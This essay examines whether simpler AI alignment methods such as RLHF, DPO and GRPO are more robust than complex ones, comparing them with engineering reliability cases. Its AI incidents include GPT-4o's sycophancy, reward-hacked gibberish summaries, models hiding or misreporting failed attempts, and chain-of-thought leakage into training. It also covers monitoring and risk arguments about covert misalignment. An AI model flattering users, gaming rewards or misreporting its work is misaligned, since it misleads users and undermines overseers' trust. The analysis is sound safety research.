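# Whether simpler alignment methods are more robust than complex ones

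## What do "simple" and "robust" mean for an alignment method?

An alignment method is a procedure meant to make an AI system pursue what its developers intend. Most methods in use today apply to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and most of these methods further train a model that can already write fluent text. They range from methods that need one set of examples and a few lines of code to methods that combine several models, several sources of feedback and many settings.

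Researchers disagree about whether simple alignment methods are also robust. Chris Leong argued in *Don't dismiss simple alignment approaches* that relatively simple techniques had gone further than he expected, though he suspected they were all still very far from sufficient. Roger Dearnaley thinks anyone proposing something more complicated than training on a purpose-built synthetic dataset should explain why the simple plan would fail. Leong thinks easy gains may remain in experimental work on trained models. For the field's older theoretical problems, he accepts the common objection that somebody would have found a simple solution by now.

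Part of the difficulty is that the same method can be called both simple and complex. Leong counts reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people prefer, among his successes for simplicity, but concedes in the same passage that it is "admittedly complex". *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) called it "a complex and often unstable procedure" and offered a replacement. Both descriptions are fair, for reasons that depend on how the training works.

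### How developers train a language model

Training starts with pretraining. Developers run a neural network over a vast body of text and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it better predicts each token (a word or a piece of one) from those before it. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) points out that this objective favours likely text over true or safe text, so a pretrained model often invents facts and follows instructions badly.

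Supervised fine-tuning is a second, much smaller round of training on examples of the responses developers want. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used about 13,000 prompts, with example answers written by hired labelers, to fine-tune InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. Training on synthetic documents uses text that developers generate for the purpose, often with another model, such as stories, articles or dialogues in which an AI behaves as they would like. These documents describe or show an AI's behavior, and the model learns it like any other pattern in text, instead of imitating supplied answers.

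RLHF usually follows supervised fine-tuning. Labelers compare two or more responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers then train a reward model on these choices: a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. They fit it so that the gap between two scores predicts the labelers' choice, by the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

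Under the Bradley–Terry model of preference, equal scores mean that labelers are equally likely to choose either response, and a score 2 points higher for response A means that they should choose A about 88% of the time. In the last stage, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely through many small updates. Training pushes up *r* − β·KL, where *r* is the reward model's score, KL measures how far the language model's output probabilities have moved from those of the fine-tuned model it started as, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the language model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

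Researchers check whether any of this carries over to new cases by using a held-out test, which they keep out of the method's development. Ouyang and colleagues split their prompts by customer, so the test prompts came from people whose prompts were never used in training. They also hired a second group of labelers who had produced none of the training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to the untuned GPT-3 at about the same rate as the labelers who had.

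Rafailov and colleagues proposed direct preference optimisation (DPO) as a replacement. It relies on the fact that, for any given reward, the model that maximises *r* − β·KL has a known form. Rearranging that form shows that *r* equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between the model's probability for a response and the starting model's probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Computing that term takes a great deal of computation, but it cancels because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between two rewards for the same prompt. Developers can therefore train the language model directly on the labelers' choices, with one loss function and no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Srivastava and Aggarwal still describe RLHF as the dominant approach to alignment, with DPO as its best-known simplification.

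### Five senses of "simple"

A method has a simple statement if a few words or a little code can describe it fully. RLHF nearly meets this standard. Developers have people compare outputs, train a model to predict their choices, then train the language model to score well on that prediction without moving far from its starting point. A programmer who knew the field could start work from that description, but with nothing else would probably fail at the first attempt. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), which describes rebuilding an early OpenAI system for summarising Reddit posts, lists more than twenty details that the short description leaves out. One of them concerns the marker that ends a text. Programmers commonly reuse that marker as filler to pad short examples to a standard length. Training ignores filler, so it ignores the real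 end markers too, and the finished model often carries on writing because it never learned to stop.

A method can also be simple in its mechanism, meaning that it has few interacting parts. RLHF is not simple in this sense. *OPPO* (2025), a paper on speeding up the training, counts four models in the usual set-up: the language model under training, the reward model, a frozen copy of the starting model for the penalty, and a value model that estimates how well a response will eventually score. It describes them as "tightly coupled" within each training step. Huang and colleagues' table of settings for the PPO stage has fourteen rows, while their table for DPO has five. Commercial pipelines add more parts. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed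 with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

A simple safety argument rests on few assumptions. The argument for RLHF assumes at least that labelers' choices track what the developers want, that the Bradley–Terry formula describes those choices well enough, that the reward model stays accurate on the unusual responses that training will produce, and that good behaviour on training prompts extends to other prompts. A method with fewer parts does not necessarily need fewer assumptions. DPO, for example, removes the separate reward model but keeps most of these assumptions. Rafailov and colleagues say that it still relies on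 a theoretical model of preference such as Bradley–Terry.

The learned rule is what the model follows after training, and it may have a short description even when the method does not. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019), an early application of RLHF to text, describes a clear case. Researchers at OpenAI trained a model to summarise using 60,000 human comparisons, and it learned mostly to copy. It copied 71% of its sentences whole from the source on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. These summaries were usually accurate. The researchers checked 30 of each kind and found 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries accurate, compared with 11 and 20 for a model that paraphrased more. But they had not wanted the model to learn this rule. Labelers even preferred the copied text to summaries written by people, 96% of the time on Reddit posts,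 and the researchers suspected that this was because copying is quick to check. More often, nobody can state the learned rule. InstructGPT's reward model, for example, had 6 billion parameters, and no one can tell what it rewards by reading them.

Finally, the target, meaning the behaviour or values that the method aims at, can be simple or complex. Positive tone is about as simple as a target gets, and Ziegler and colleagues got good results on positive-sounding text with only 2,500 comparisons. The most complex target is everything that people care about. Katja Grace's *But exactly how complex and fragile* sets out, and then questions, the traditional argument that alignment is hard because human value is both complex and fragile. On this argument, the future we want is hard to write down, and a description with even a small error would fit mostly worthless futures. RLHF avoids the need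 for a written description by asking people to compare examples, but in practice it aims at something narrower than human values. Ouyang and colleagues say that they aligned InstructGPT to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly some 40 contractors and the researchers who instructed them. Those contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

So RLHF is simple to state, but it has a complicated mechanism, a safety argument with several doubtful assumptions, a learned reward that no one can read, and a moderately complex target. These judgments exclude the pretrained network that every method discussed so far relies on. The network is so complex that no method would be simple if it were included, so it is more useful to compare what each method adds to it.

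### What a method can be robust to

A robust method keeps its effect when something changes, and the word means little until one names the change.

The most familiar change is a shift to prompts, users or tasks unlike those in training. InstructGPT handled this reasonably well. It could summarise and answer questions about computer code, and sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English, though its training data contained very little of either.

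Optimisation pressure is harsher because something is actively searching for weak points. That can be an adversary who tries thousands of prompts, or the training process itself, which finds whatever scores well on a measure even if the measure no longer tracks what it was meant to. Huang and colleagues saw this in two runs of their smallest model, which had 1 billion parameters. Both runs drifted unusually far from the starting model and earned a higher total reward than the other runs, even after the penalty for that drift. Their summaries were strings of words run together without spaces, and GPT-3.5, as an outside judge, preferred them to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The optimisation had worked correctly, but the reward model scored text of that kind too highly.

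Builders' mistakes include bugs, bad settings and bad data. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes one kind of bad data as ubiquitous, namely comparisons in which the label points to the wrong response. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (October 2026) reports that fine-tuning a leading reward model on only 1,000 harmful comparisons from one subject area inverted its preferences in seven other areas. The same data had a less complete effect on the language model from which the reward model was built. If this finding is right, the separate reward model in RLHF is a weak point as well as an extra part.

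A method's settings are a less obvious risk, and making the method simple to state does little to reduce it. SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization), a descendant of DPO, removes even the frozen copy of the starting model that DPO uses. Yet *ξ-DPO* (2026) mostly analyzes why SimPO's two main settings are so hard to choose, then proposes a version with one setting that developers can compute from their data.

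Many alignment researchers worry most about whether methods will keep working as models become more capable, which is also the change that experiments test least well. A method that works on today's models might fail on more capable ones, for example because people can no longer tell good work from bad and so can't provide reliable comparisons. Researchers are developing some responses, including schemes described in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* in which weaker but trusted models monitor stronger ones. The available evidence comes from tests on larger models, and it is indirect because size is only a rough proxy for capability. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) notes that when developers apply DPO in repeated rounds with a model supplying the preferences, it can become unstable as models get bigger and the rounds add up, especially if the preferences contain errors. Size has also been a problem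 for RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model partly because training one with 175 billion parameters could be unstable.

### A form of the claim that evidence could refute

"Simpler methods are more robust" is too vague to test. A testable version is that, of two methods with the same goal and resources, the one that is simpler in a stated sense will lose less of its effect under a stated change. Five senses of "simple" and four kinds of change make twenty such claims, and there is no reason to expect them to be all true or all false.

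A fair comparison gives simple and complex methods the same goal and resources. If the goals differ, a method that attempts little will look more robust than one that attempts a lot, as training for cheerful prose would beside training for good judgement. Simpler methods also often need fewer resources. DPO, for example, doesn't require developers to generate fresh text during training. A laboratory that put the resources this saves into collecting more preference comparisons might attribute to simplicity an improvement that came from the extra data.

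"Loses less of its effect" also needs a baseline. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of labelers in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of labelers in the held-out group 69.6% of the time. Random guessing would score 50%, so the effect fell from 22.4 points to 19.6, a loss of one eighth. A method that fell from 60% to 59% would lose only one tenth of its effect but would still predict worse in both settings. A developer choosing between methods therefore has to consider how large each method's effect was to begin with, as well as its robustness in this sense.

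Two cases show that the answer can depend on which kind of simplicity is paired with which kind of change. In the first, simplicity means having few interacting parts, and the change is a mistake by the builder. Ziegler and colleagues ran most of their summarisation experiments "online", with data collection, reward-model training and reinforcement learning all running at once and feeding into one another. They reported that a bug in any of the three would break the entire process, and that they could often find a fault only by switching temporarily to an offline version, which keeps the stages separate. For later work they planned to collect data in batches and freeze the reward model while the language model trained. This supports the claim that simpler methods are more robust, though the evidence is engineers' experience rather than a controlled measurement. With the same number of labels,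 however, human judges preferred the online system's summaries to the offline system's about 65% of the time, although the researchers warned that results varied considerably from run to run.

If simplicity still means having fewer parts, but the threat is now new situations, the evidence points the other way. Huang and colleagues trained DPO models and ordinary reward models on the same comparisons in the same order, with matching settings, then used the algebra described above to calculate the reward implied by each DPO model. They deliberately chose unfamiliar test comparisons, which drew on 241 pairings of source models, compared with 47 in the training data. DPO's implied reward picked the labelers' favourite less often than the separate reward model did, at all three model sizes and across four repetitions. The researchers did not establish the cause, but they suggested that a reward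 model can change its score through a single final layer, while DPO must shift the probabilities of many tokens to do the same. The test measured accuracy at ranking summaries, which is not the same as the quality of the summaries a model writes. It also shows which method did better on unfamiliar data, not how much accuracy each lost in moving to that data.

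## Why would fewer parts and assumptions mean fewer failures?

The online system in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* failed whenever one of its three tasks did. Engineers call this a series system, and its reliability falls quickly as parts are added. People who favour simple methods make two other arguments, one about interactions between parts and one about the number of assumptions in a safety argument. The mathematics behind all three arguments is simple and correct, but their premises are more doubtful. Developers have documented enough training errors to check some of those premises.

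### When every part must work

Suppose that a method works only if all of its *n* parts work, that each part works with probability *p*, and that a failure in one part makes failures elsewhere neither more nor less likely. Then

P(method works) = p^n.

If each part is 99% reliable, a method with ten parts works about 90% of the time and a method with fifty parts about 61% of the time. For the larger method to work 90% of the time, each part would have to be 99.8% reliable, which means it would fail about a fifth as often.

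Real parts rarely fail independently. The same engineer may have written several of them, or they may all depend on the same data. Failing together makes a series system more reliable. If ten parts that each work 99% of the time always failed together, the method would work 99% of the time instead of 90%, so the formula tends to underestimate reliability.

It is also often false that every part must work, because some parts are backups. Suppose one monitor catches 90% of a model's harmful responses, and a second monitor catches 90% of those that get past the first. Only 1% now reach users, compared with 10% before, and the safer system is the one with more parts. (The gain shrinks if both monitors tend to miss the same responses.)

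Parts also differ in reliability. One component that works 80% of the time is worse than a chain of ten components that each work 99% of the time. A laboratory that replaced ten well-tested components with a single new one might end up with a simpler method that fails twice as often.

*p* is hard to know when something is searching for weaknesses. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an example from computer security. A program accepts one kilobyte of input and misbehaves on 10^100 of the roughly 10^2,400 possible inputs. Testing a billion random inputs a second would not find a bad one before the universe ended, but an attacker who understands the program may still find one. The dialogue's expert adds that the search matters more than the attacker. Reinforcement learning is also a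 search, so a reward model that is right on 99% of ordinary responses may be wrong on most of the responses that training ends up producing. Neither a short chain nor a long one is reliable if *p* was measured on the wrong inputs.

### Interactions between parts

A method can also fail when every part works as designed, because two parts combine badly. A method with *n* parts has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so going from ten parts to fifty raises the number of pairs from 45 to 1,225. The number of possible groups of three grows even faster, from 120 to 19,600.

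This count supports a claim about failure only if a roughly constant share of pairs interact harmfully. If each pair has one chance in a thousand of doing so, independently of the others, a method with ten parts avoids every harmful interaction about 96% of the time and a method with fifty parts about 29% of the time. We also have to assume that builders are worse at finding bad combinations than bad parts, which seems likely because they can test fifty parts one at a time but cannot test every combination.

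The assumption of a constant share is the weaker one, because builders partly decide which parts can affect one another. If they divide fifty parts into ten modules of five, and each module interacts with the others only as a unit, there are 100 pairs inside the modules and 45 between them. The total of 145 is about an eighth of the original number. The move to batched training planned in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* was a change of this kind, since it kept all the parts but let engineers work on one alone when something went wrong.

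Alignment training limits how separate the parts of a method can be. Different teams may write different rewards and keep their code entirely separate, but all of those rewards adjust the parameters of the same network. Separating the code therefore does not guarantee that what the model learns from one reward will stay apart from what it learns from another.

### Safety arguments with fewer assumptions

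In MIRI's dialogue a security expert called Coral tells a philanthropist called Amber that a system's security rests on a story about why the system is safe, and that the story should need as few assumptions as possible. The reasoning behind this is firmer than the other two arguments. If the story needs both A and B, the probability that it holds is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A),

which cannot be greater than P(A). This is true whether or not the assumptions are independent. Adding a necessary assumption leaves the probability unchanged at best.

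Coral gives the example of a file of passwords. Amber would encrypt the file and hide the key elsewhere on the disk. Coral replies that if the computer can decrypt the file, an attacker may be able to make it do so. Hiding seven keys in seven places would hardly help, because an attacker who has found two can probably read the whole disk. The extra code for hiding keys may also contain the bug that makes this possible. Coral would instead store only a one-way hash of each password, which the computer can use to check a login but cannot easily turn back into the password. The system's safety then no longer depends on keeping the file secret.

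The hash also relies on an assumption, that nobody can reverse it. Coral accepts this, and as a second defence she would still stop attackers from reading the file. She has replaced an assumption she had no good reason to believe with one that cryptographers have studied closely.

Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to advanced AI. When someone told him that an AI system was unlikely to improve very fast overnight while no one was watching, he replied that developers should not have to guess. The system could measure its own improvement and, past a set amount, suspend itself until a programmer had checked it. It would then be safe however fast it improved, provided the mechanism worked. This adds a new assumption, but engineers can test a suspension mechanism much more easily than a forecast.

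Coral concedes that two true assumptions are better than one false one, and that "simplicity isn't everything". The inequality ranks two arguments only when one needs everything the other needs and something more. Otherwise, we have to compare the probabilities themselves. Three independent assumptions, each 95% likely to be true, have about an 86% chance of all being true, which is much better than a single assumption at 70%. Counting assumptions is also easy to manipulate, because a claim as large as "the reward model is accurate on every response" can be counted as one. An extra line of defence that would be enough by itself makes safety more likely, since P(A or B) is at least P(A). Coral approves of such fallbacks if they do not make the system harder to understand, but she wants one main defence that she expects to hold.

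Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report shows how tangled the assumptions in a safety argument can become. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued from a series of numbered claims that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the claims one at a time in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to plan and act without leaving visible traces. Claim 3 is that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to exist without Anthropic's knowledge, and Claim 6 is that if it does exist, something would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe.

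The eight claims depend so heavily on one another that multiplying their probabilities together would be a mistake. The report acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. Claims 3 and 6 could fail together, even though Claim 6 looks like a backup for Claim 3, because a model that could hide its plans would be harder both to diagnose and to stop. Mowshowitz rejects Claim 6 for a related reason, that developers are unlikely to have guarded against a problem they have not detected. Much of the argument would still depend on Claim 1 if the list were shorter.

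### Complexity inside a learned component

All three arguments rely on counting things that builders can list. A short method may depend mostly on something they cannot list, such as what a reward model has learned. Rewriting the method in fewer lines would not make that easier to check.

A method with very few parts can also leave important behaviour undecided. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, studied GRPO, one of the plainest forms of reinforcement learning in current use. GRPO has a model write several answers to the same problem and makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. In this study, the reward depended only on the outcome. Repeated training runs produced models with similar accuracy, but the models differed far more in whether they admitted that an attempt had failed, kept quiet about it or presented it as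 a success. Small differences in numerical rounding and sampling were enough to change this behaviour, even when the objective and the earlier training were identical. Feng and colleagues also ran experiments with neutral behaviours, and concluded more generally that behaviour is especially likely to vary between runs when training constrains it only weakly.

Every part of the method worked as intended in these runs, so p^n would not have predicted the problem. There was also only one reward, so it could not have come from rewards interacting. The problem was that the method gave the model no signal to report failure honestly. The obvious remedy is to reward honest reporting, but that would add another part and another signal that could be wrong.

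### The flipped reward of 2019

OpenAI's post *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a well-known accident in the company's early RLHF experiments. The researchers were training a model to continue stories in a positive tone when they reorganised their code and introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward.

OpenAI explains that reversing the reward would usually produce incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. This makes most sense if "reward" here means the whole quantity that training maximises, *r* − β·KL. Reversing all of it gives −*r* + β·KL, which rewards the model for drifting as far as possible from ordinary language. Reversing the penalty a second time gives −*r* − β·KL, so the penalty works again and only the judgement of good and bad text is backwards.

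With the correct objective, the ideal model's probability for each text is the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(*r*/β), then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. With the bug, the factor becomes e^(−*r*/β). If two texts start out equally likely, their scores differ by 2 points, and β is 1, correct training makes the better text about 7.4 times as likely as the worse one. The bug reverses that ratio, but the output is still fluent.

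Labelers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, so the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep and didn't find out until training had finished.

A plain mistake caused this, and a simpler method would not have prevented it. If a programmer gave DPO the preferred and rejected responses in the wrong order, the result would be the same e^(−*r*/β) factor and the same fluent, offensive model. Supervised fine-tuning would probably have fared better, because a model trained to avoid its training examples soon writes nonsense, which somebody would notice.

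The extra penalty did make the accident worse in one respect, because it kept the bad text readable. Removing it would be a poor remedy, because correct training needs it too. OpenAI instead suggested adding a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker can pull to stop the production line. This would have let any labeler halt the training.

### The GPT-4o update of 2025

The flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is a better candidate for a failure caused by complexity. The update combined several proposed improvements, including better use of user feedback, improved memory and fresher data. OpenAI says it often tests many small adjustments independently, then combines them in one model and evaluates that model before launch.

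An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up to this result. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 1 point below a candid one, while users' thumbs-up ratings score it 3 points above. The flattering answer comes out 0.6 points behind if the main reward has 90% of the weight, but 0.2 points ahead if that share falls to 70%. Only the weights have changed, so a developer who examined either signal alone would find nothing new.

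OpenAI's explanation has this form, but the company said only that each change "may have played a part". Its account includes no results from training with one change left out at a time, which would be the direct way to tell whether the changes interacted or one of them caused the problem alone. The user-feedback signal might have produced flattery by itself if it was weighted heavily enough. A method that used only thumbs-up ratings would have had fewer parts than OpenAI's and would probably have flattered users more.

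The decision to release the model is easier to explain and had little to do with complexity. OpenAI evaluated the combined model rather than relying on separate tests of each change, but none of its deployment tests measured sycophancy. The standard evaluations looked good, users in a small trial liked the model, and the company launched it even though some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off. An update with a single change could have passed the same checks. Afterwards OpenAI used the previous version of the model as a backup, which took about 24 hours to restore.

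### Training errors disclosed in 2026

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports a more trivial failure but gives better evidence for an interaction. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, this reward tended to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins or gremlins. The personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of the mentions of "goblin".

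OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. It then compared responses with and without the instructions during training and found that mentions of the creatures had increased by nearly the same proportion in both. It also found many mentions of goblins in GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning examples. Such examples can include text written by earlier models, so a quirk rewarded in one stage of training could return in another as an example to imitate.

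Rewarding goblins was a simple mistake that could have happened in a system with a single reward. The argument from interactions does predict their spread, because one network learned from all the rewards and its outputs became training data. OpenAI dropped the personality and the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause.

A more serious error concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Developers read this text for signs that the model intends to misbehave. If the text is also exposed to the training reward, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good, so developers try to keep the two apart. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses a failure to keep them apart, which Anthropic had disclosed in its *Alignment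 Risk Update* (2026). A technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and also affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate, much smaller exposure had already occurred with Opus 4.6.

In what it calls wild speculation, Redwood Research suggests that many groups were probably building training environments (tasks with their own scoring code) in parallel, any of them could make the mistake, and nobody was responsible for checking them all. If so, the mistake was a plain error that complexity made more likely. If each of 100 environments independently has a 1% chance of containing the mistake, the chance that at least one contains it is 63%. The p^n formula applies again, but here it gives the chance that the whole system is flawless. One faulty environment spoils only part of the training.

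Inspecting 100 random examples of exactly what the reward function received, as Redwood Research suggests, could have caught the larger error. That error affected 8% of episodes, so a sample of 100 would include at least one affected episode about 99.98% of the time. The same check would almost certainly have missed the smaller exposure, which affected fewer than one episode in 10,000.

How much the error mattered depended on how heavily the safety argument relied on reading the models' reasoning. Redwood Research noted that Anthropic's case at the time did not rely on this much, so the case could survive without it, much as Coral's system survives a stolen password file. By August, Anthropic seems to have relied on it more. Mowshowitz reads the newer Risk Report as presuming that Anthropic detects misalignment mainly through reasoning traces, and the same report disclosed further exposure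 of that reasoning to grading.

OpenAI made a similar mistake. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the models that graded transcripts during some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning could see the reasoning of the models being trained. OpenAI discovered this after it built an automated scanner for such errors and ran it on past training. The scanner made OpenAI's process more complex, but the training did not depend on it. If the scanner broke, the models would train as before, and the main danger would be that people trusted it when it found no errors.

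## What does engineering show about simplicity and reliability?

OpenAI's scanner for exposed reasoning was an extra part that training could do without. Engineers have decades of experience with such additions in aircraft, rockets and operating systems, and have studied many of the failures closely. Their experience favours small designs where somebody has to check every part, and extra safeguards where these are unlikely to fail for the same reason as the thing they protect. Designers have often assumed that their safeguards meet this condition, and have sometimes been badly wrong.

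### The case for small designs

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight principles for secure systems in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of them, economy of mechanism, is to keep a system as simple and small as possible. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* explains that a simpler design is easier to test and validate, though on this view someone still has to check it.

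Saltzer and Schroeder did not object to extra parts as such, as two of their other principles show. Separation of privilege is the principle that a lock that needs two keys is better than a lock that needs one, where feasible. Least common mechanism is the principle that designers should minimise any machinery that all users share and depend on.

The seL4 kernel shows that a small design can make it possible to prove that software meets its specification. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the computer, so a bug in it can defeat every other protection. seL4 is a microkernel, which does only a few basic jobs and leaves the rest, such as managing files, to ordinary programs. In *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues reported a computer-checked proof that the kernel's C code always behaves as a precise specification requires.

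Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, reports that the kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly, and that the proof covers 7,500 lines of the C. The proof is about 200,000 lines long, or 27 lines for each line of code it covers. The whole project, including design, documentation and research into new tools, took about 25 person-years, or one person-year for every 300 verified lines. At that rate, a million-line program would take more than 3,000 person-years, which is probably an underestimate because larger programs have more interactions to reason about.

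The original proof assumed that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code were correct. Later work extended it to the compiled program, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. The seL4 project also keeps ordinary tests, partly for code that the proof assumes is correct. A working computer still needs the programs that the designers left out of the kernel, so their complexity remains elsewhere in the system. The example therefore supports limiting the size of the part that everything else must rely on, even if the system around it is large.

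In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued more broadly that a system that is both interactively complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have a serious accident, however careful its operators are. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that operators do not expect or cannot see at the time. It is tightly coupled if one event quickly leads to the next, with little slack for anyone to step in. Perrow reasoned that small failures in such a system will eventually combine in a way that nobody foresaw. He called the resulting accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

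Perrow distrusted many added safety devices for the same reason. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a study of how regulators judge aircraft, reports that Perrow thought the Space Shuttle's many backups made its workings mysterious even to its designers. His theory is hard to test because he placed systems on his two scales by judgement, and it is easy to call a system complex after it has failed.

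### When a second safeguard helps

A system that needs every part to work becomes less reliable with each added part, but a backup is meant to make it more reliable. Suppose a safeguard fails once in 1,000 uses, and a second safeguard with the same failure rate can do the whole job alone. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million uses.

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables both. If *p* is the failure rate of each safeguard and *β* is the share of failures with a common cause, then

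P(both fail) = *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)².

With *p* = 0.001 and *β* = 0.1, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is less than a millionth, so the pair fails about once in 10,000 uses. That is a tenth as often as one safeguard alone, but a hundred times as often as if the two failed independently.

A third safeguard of the same kind would cut the failure rate by less than 1% if the common cause disables it too. Reducing the shared part of the failures from a tenth to a hundredth would cut the rate about ninefold, to roughly once in 91,000 uses. An engineer in this position who already has two safeguards should therefore spend any further money on making them less alike.

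Airlines have learned from accidents and near misses that a single cause can disable several redundant parts at once. In June 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew through a cloud of volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean, and all four engines failed. They restarted after the aircraft descended out of the cloud. The aircraft could fly on one engine, and Downer writes that the industry thought a quadruple failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault. In 1996 the guidance computer on the first Ariane 5 rocket shut down when its software produced a number too large to handle. Control passed to a backup, which failed in the same way because it had the same software and inputs.

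Regulators would like to know *β* in advance, but they can't easily measure it. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires safety-critical parts of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours. One test rig would take about 114,000 years to run that long. Manufacturers instead measure the failure rate of each backup and multiply the rates, which gives a very low combined rate if the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software at such low failure rates. They also found the subjective arguments for independence too weak to accept it as an axiom.

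### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Physical parts often wear out at different times, so a spare can work when the original has failed. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that this reasoning does not automatically apply to mistakes in software design. An identical copy contains the same mistake. N-version programming tries to avoid this problem by giving one specification to several programmers, running all their programs at once and accepting the majority answer. The method depends on programmers making different mistakes when they work separately.

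Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran all the programs on the same million random cases and compared 241 results per case with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

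Six of the programs never failed, and the worst gave correct results more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 127 such cases. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically valid but can give a wrong answer when the computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either zero or 180 degrees. Many of the joint failures involved a program from each university, so bad habits learned at the same university can't explain all of them. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as the others.

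The published counts also allow a fairer assessment of the method than the headline result does. A program chosen at random failed on about 700 cases in a million. With three programs chosen at random, at least two would have failed on about 37 cases in a million. If the programs failed independently, this figure would be about 1. A two-out-of-three vote would therefore have removed roughly 95% of failures, but it would have required writing the program three times and would still have failed some thirty times as often as the theory predicted.

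Knight and Leveson wrote that their result might not extend to other programs, and that multiple versions could still be worth having if engineers allowed for shared failures. The programs were short, between 327 and 1,004 lines, so the experiment provides little evidence about faults that arise when the parts of a large system interact. Some proponents of the method criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

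### How an extra safeguard can do harm

A backup can be nearly useless if the same cause can disable both it and the main system, but that alone doesn't make the system less safe than it was without the backup. Adding a backup can reduce safety if, for example, the backup has its own dangerous way of failing.

Downer gives an example with deliberately unreliable engines. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. Otherwise, the aircraft can fly as long as one engine still works. The chance of disaster is 10% with one engine and 2.8% with two. With four, it is very unlikely that all the engines will simply stop, but twice as many could explode, so the chance of disaster rises to 3.9%. Boeing used the same reasoning, with far better engines, when it argued that its 777 was safer with two engines than with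 four.

The machinery that manages backups can also fail. Something has to detect that an engine has stopped and respond correctly. If that is a machine, backing it up would require another machine to choose between the two. In 1989, one engine failed on a British Midland aircraft near Kegworth in England. The crew shut down the working one, and the crash killed 47 people. Designers can also misjudge what a failure will look like. A Boeing 777 pitched upwards after leaving Perth in 2005 because a faulty sensor sent out a high voltage. The sensor had a backup, but the designers had assumed that a broken sensor would send out no voltage.

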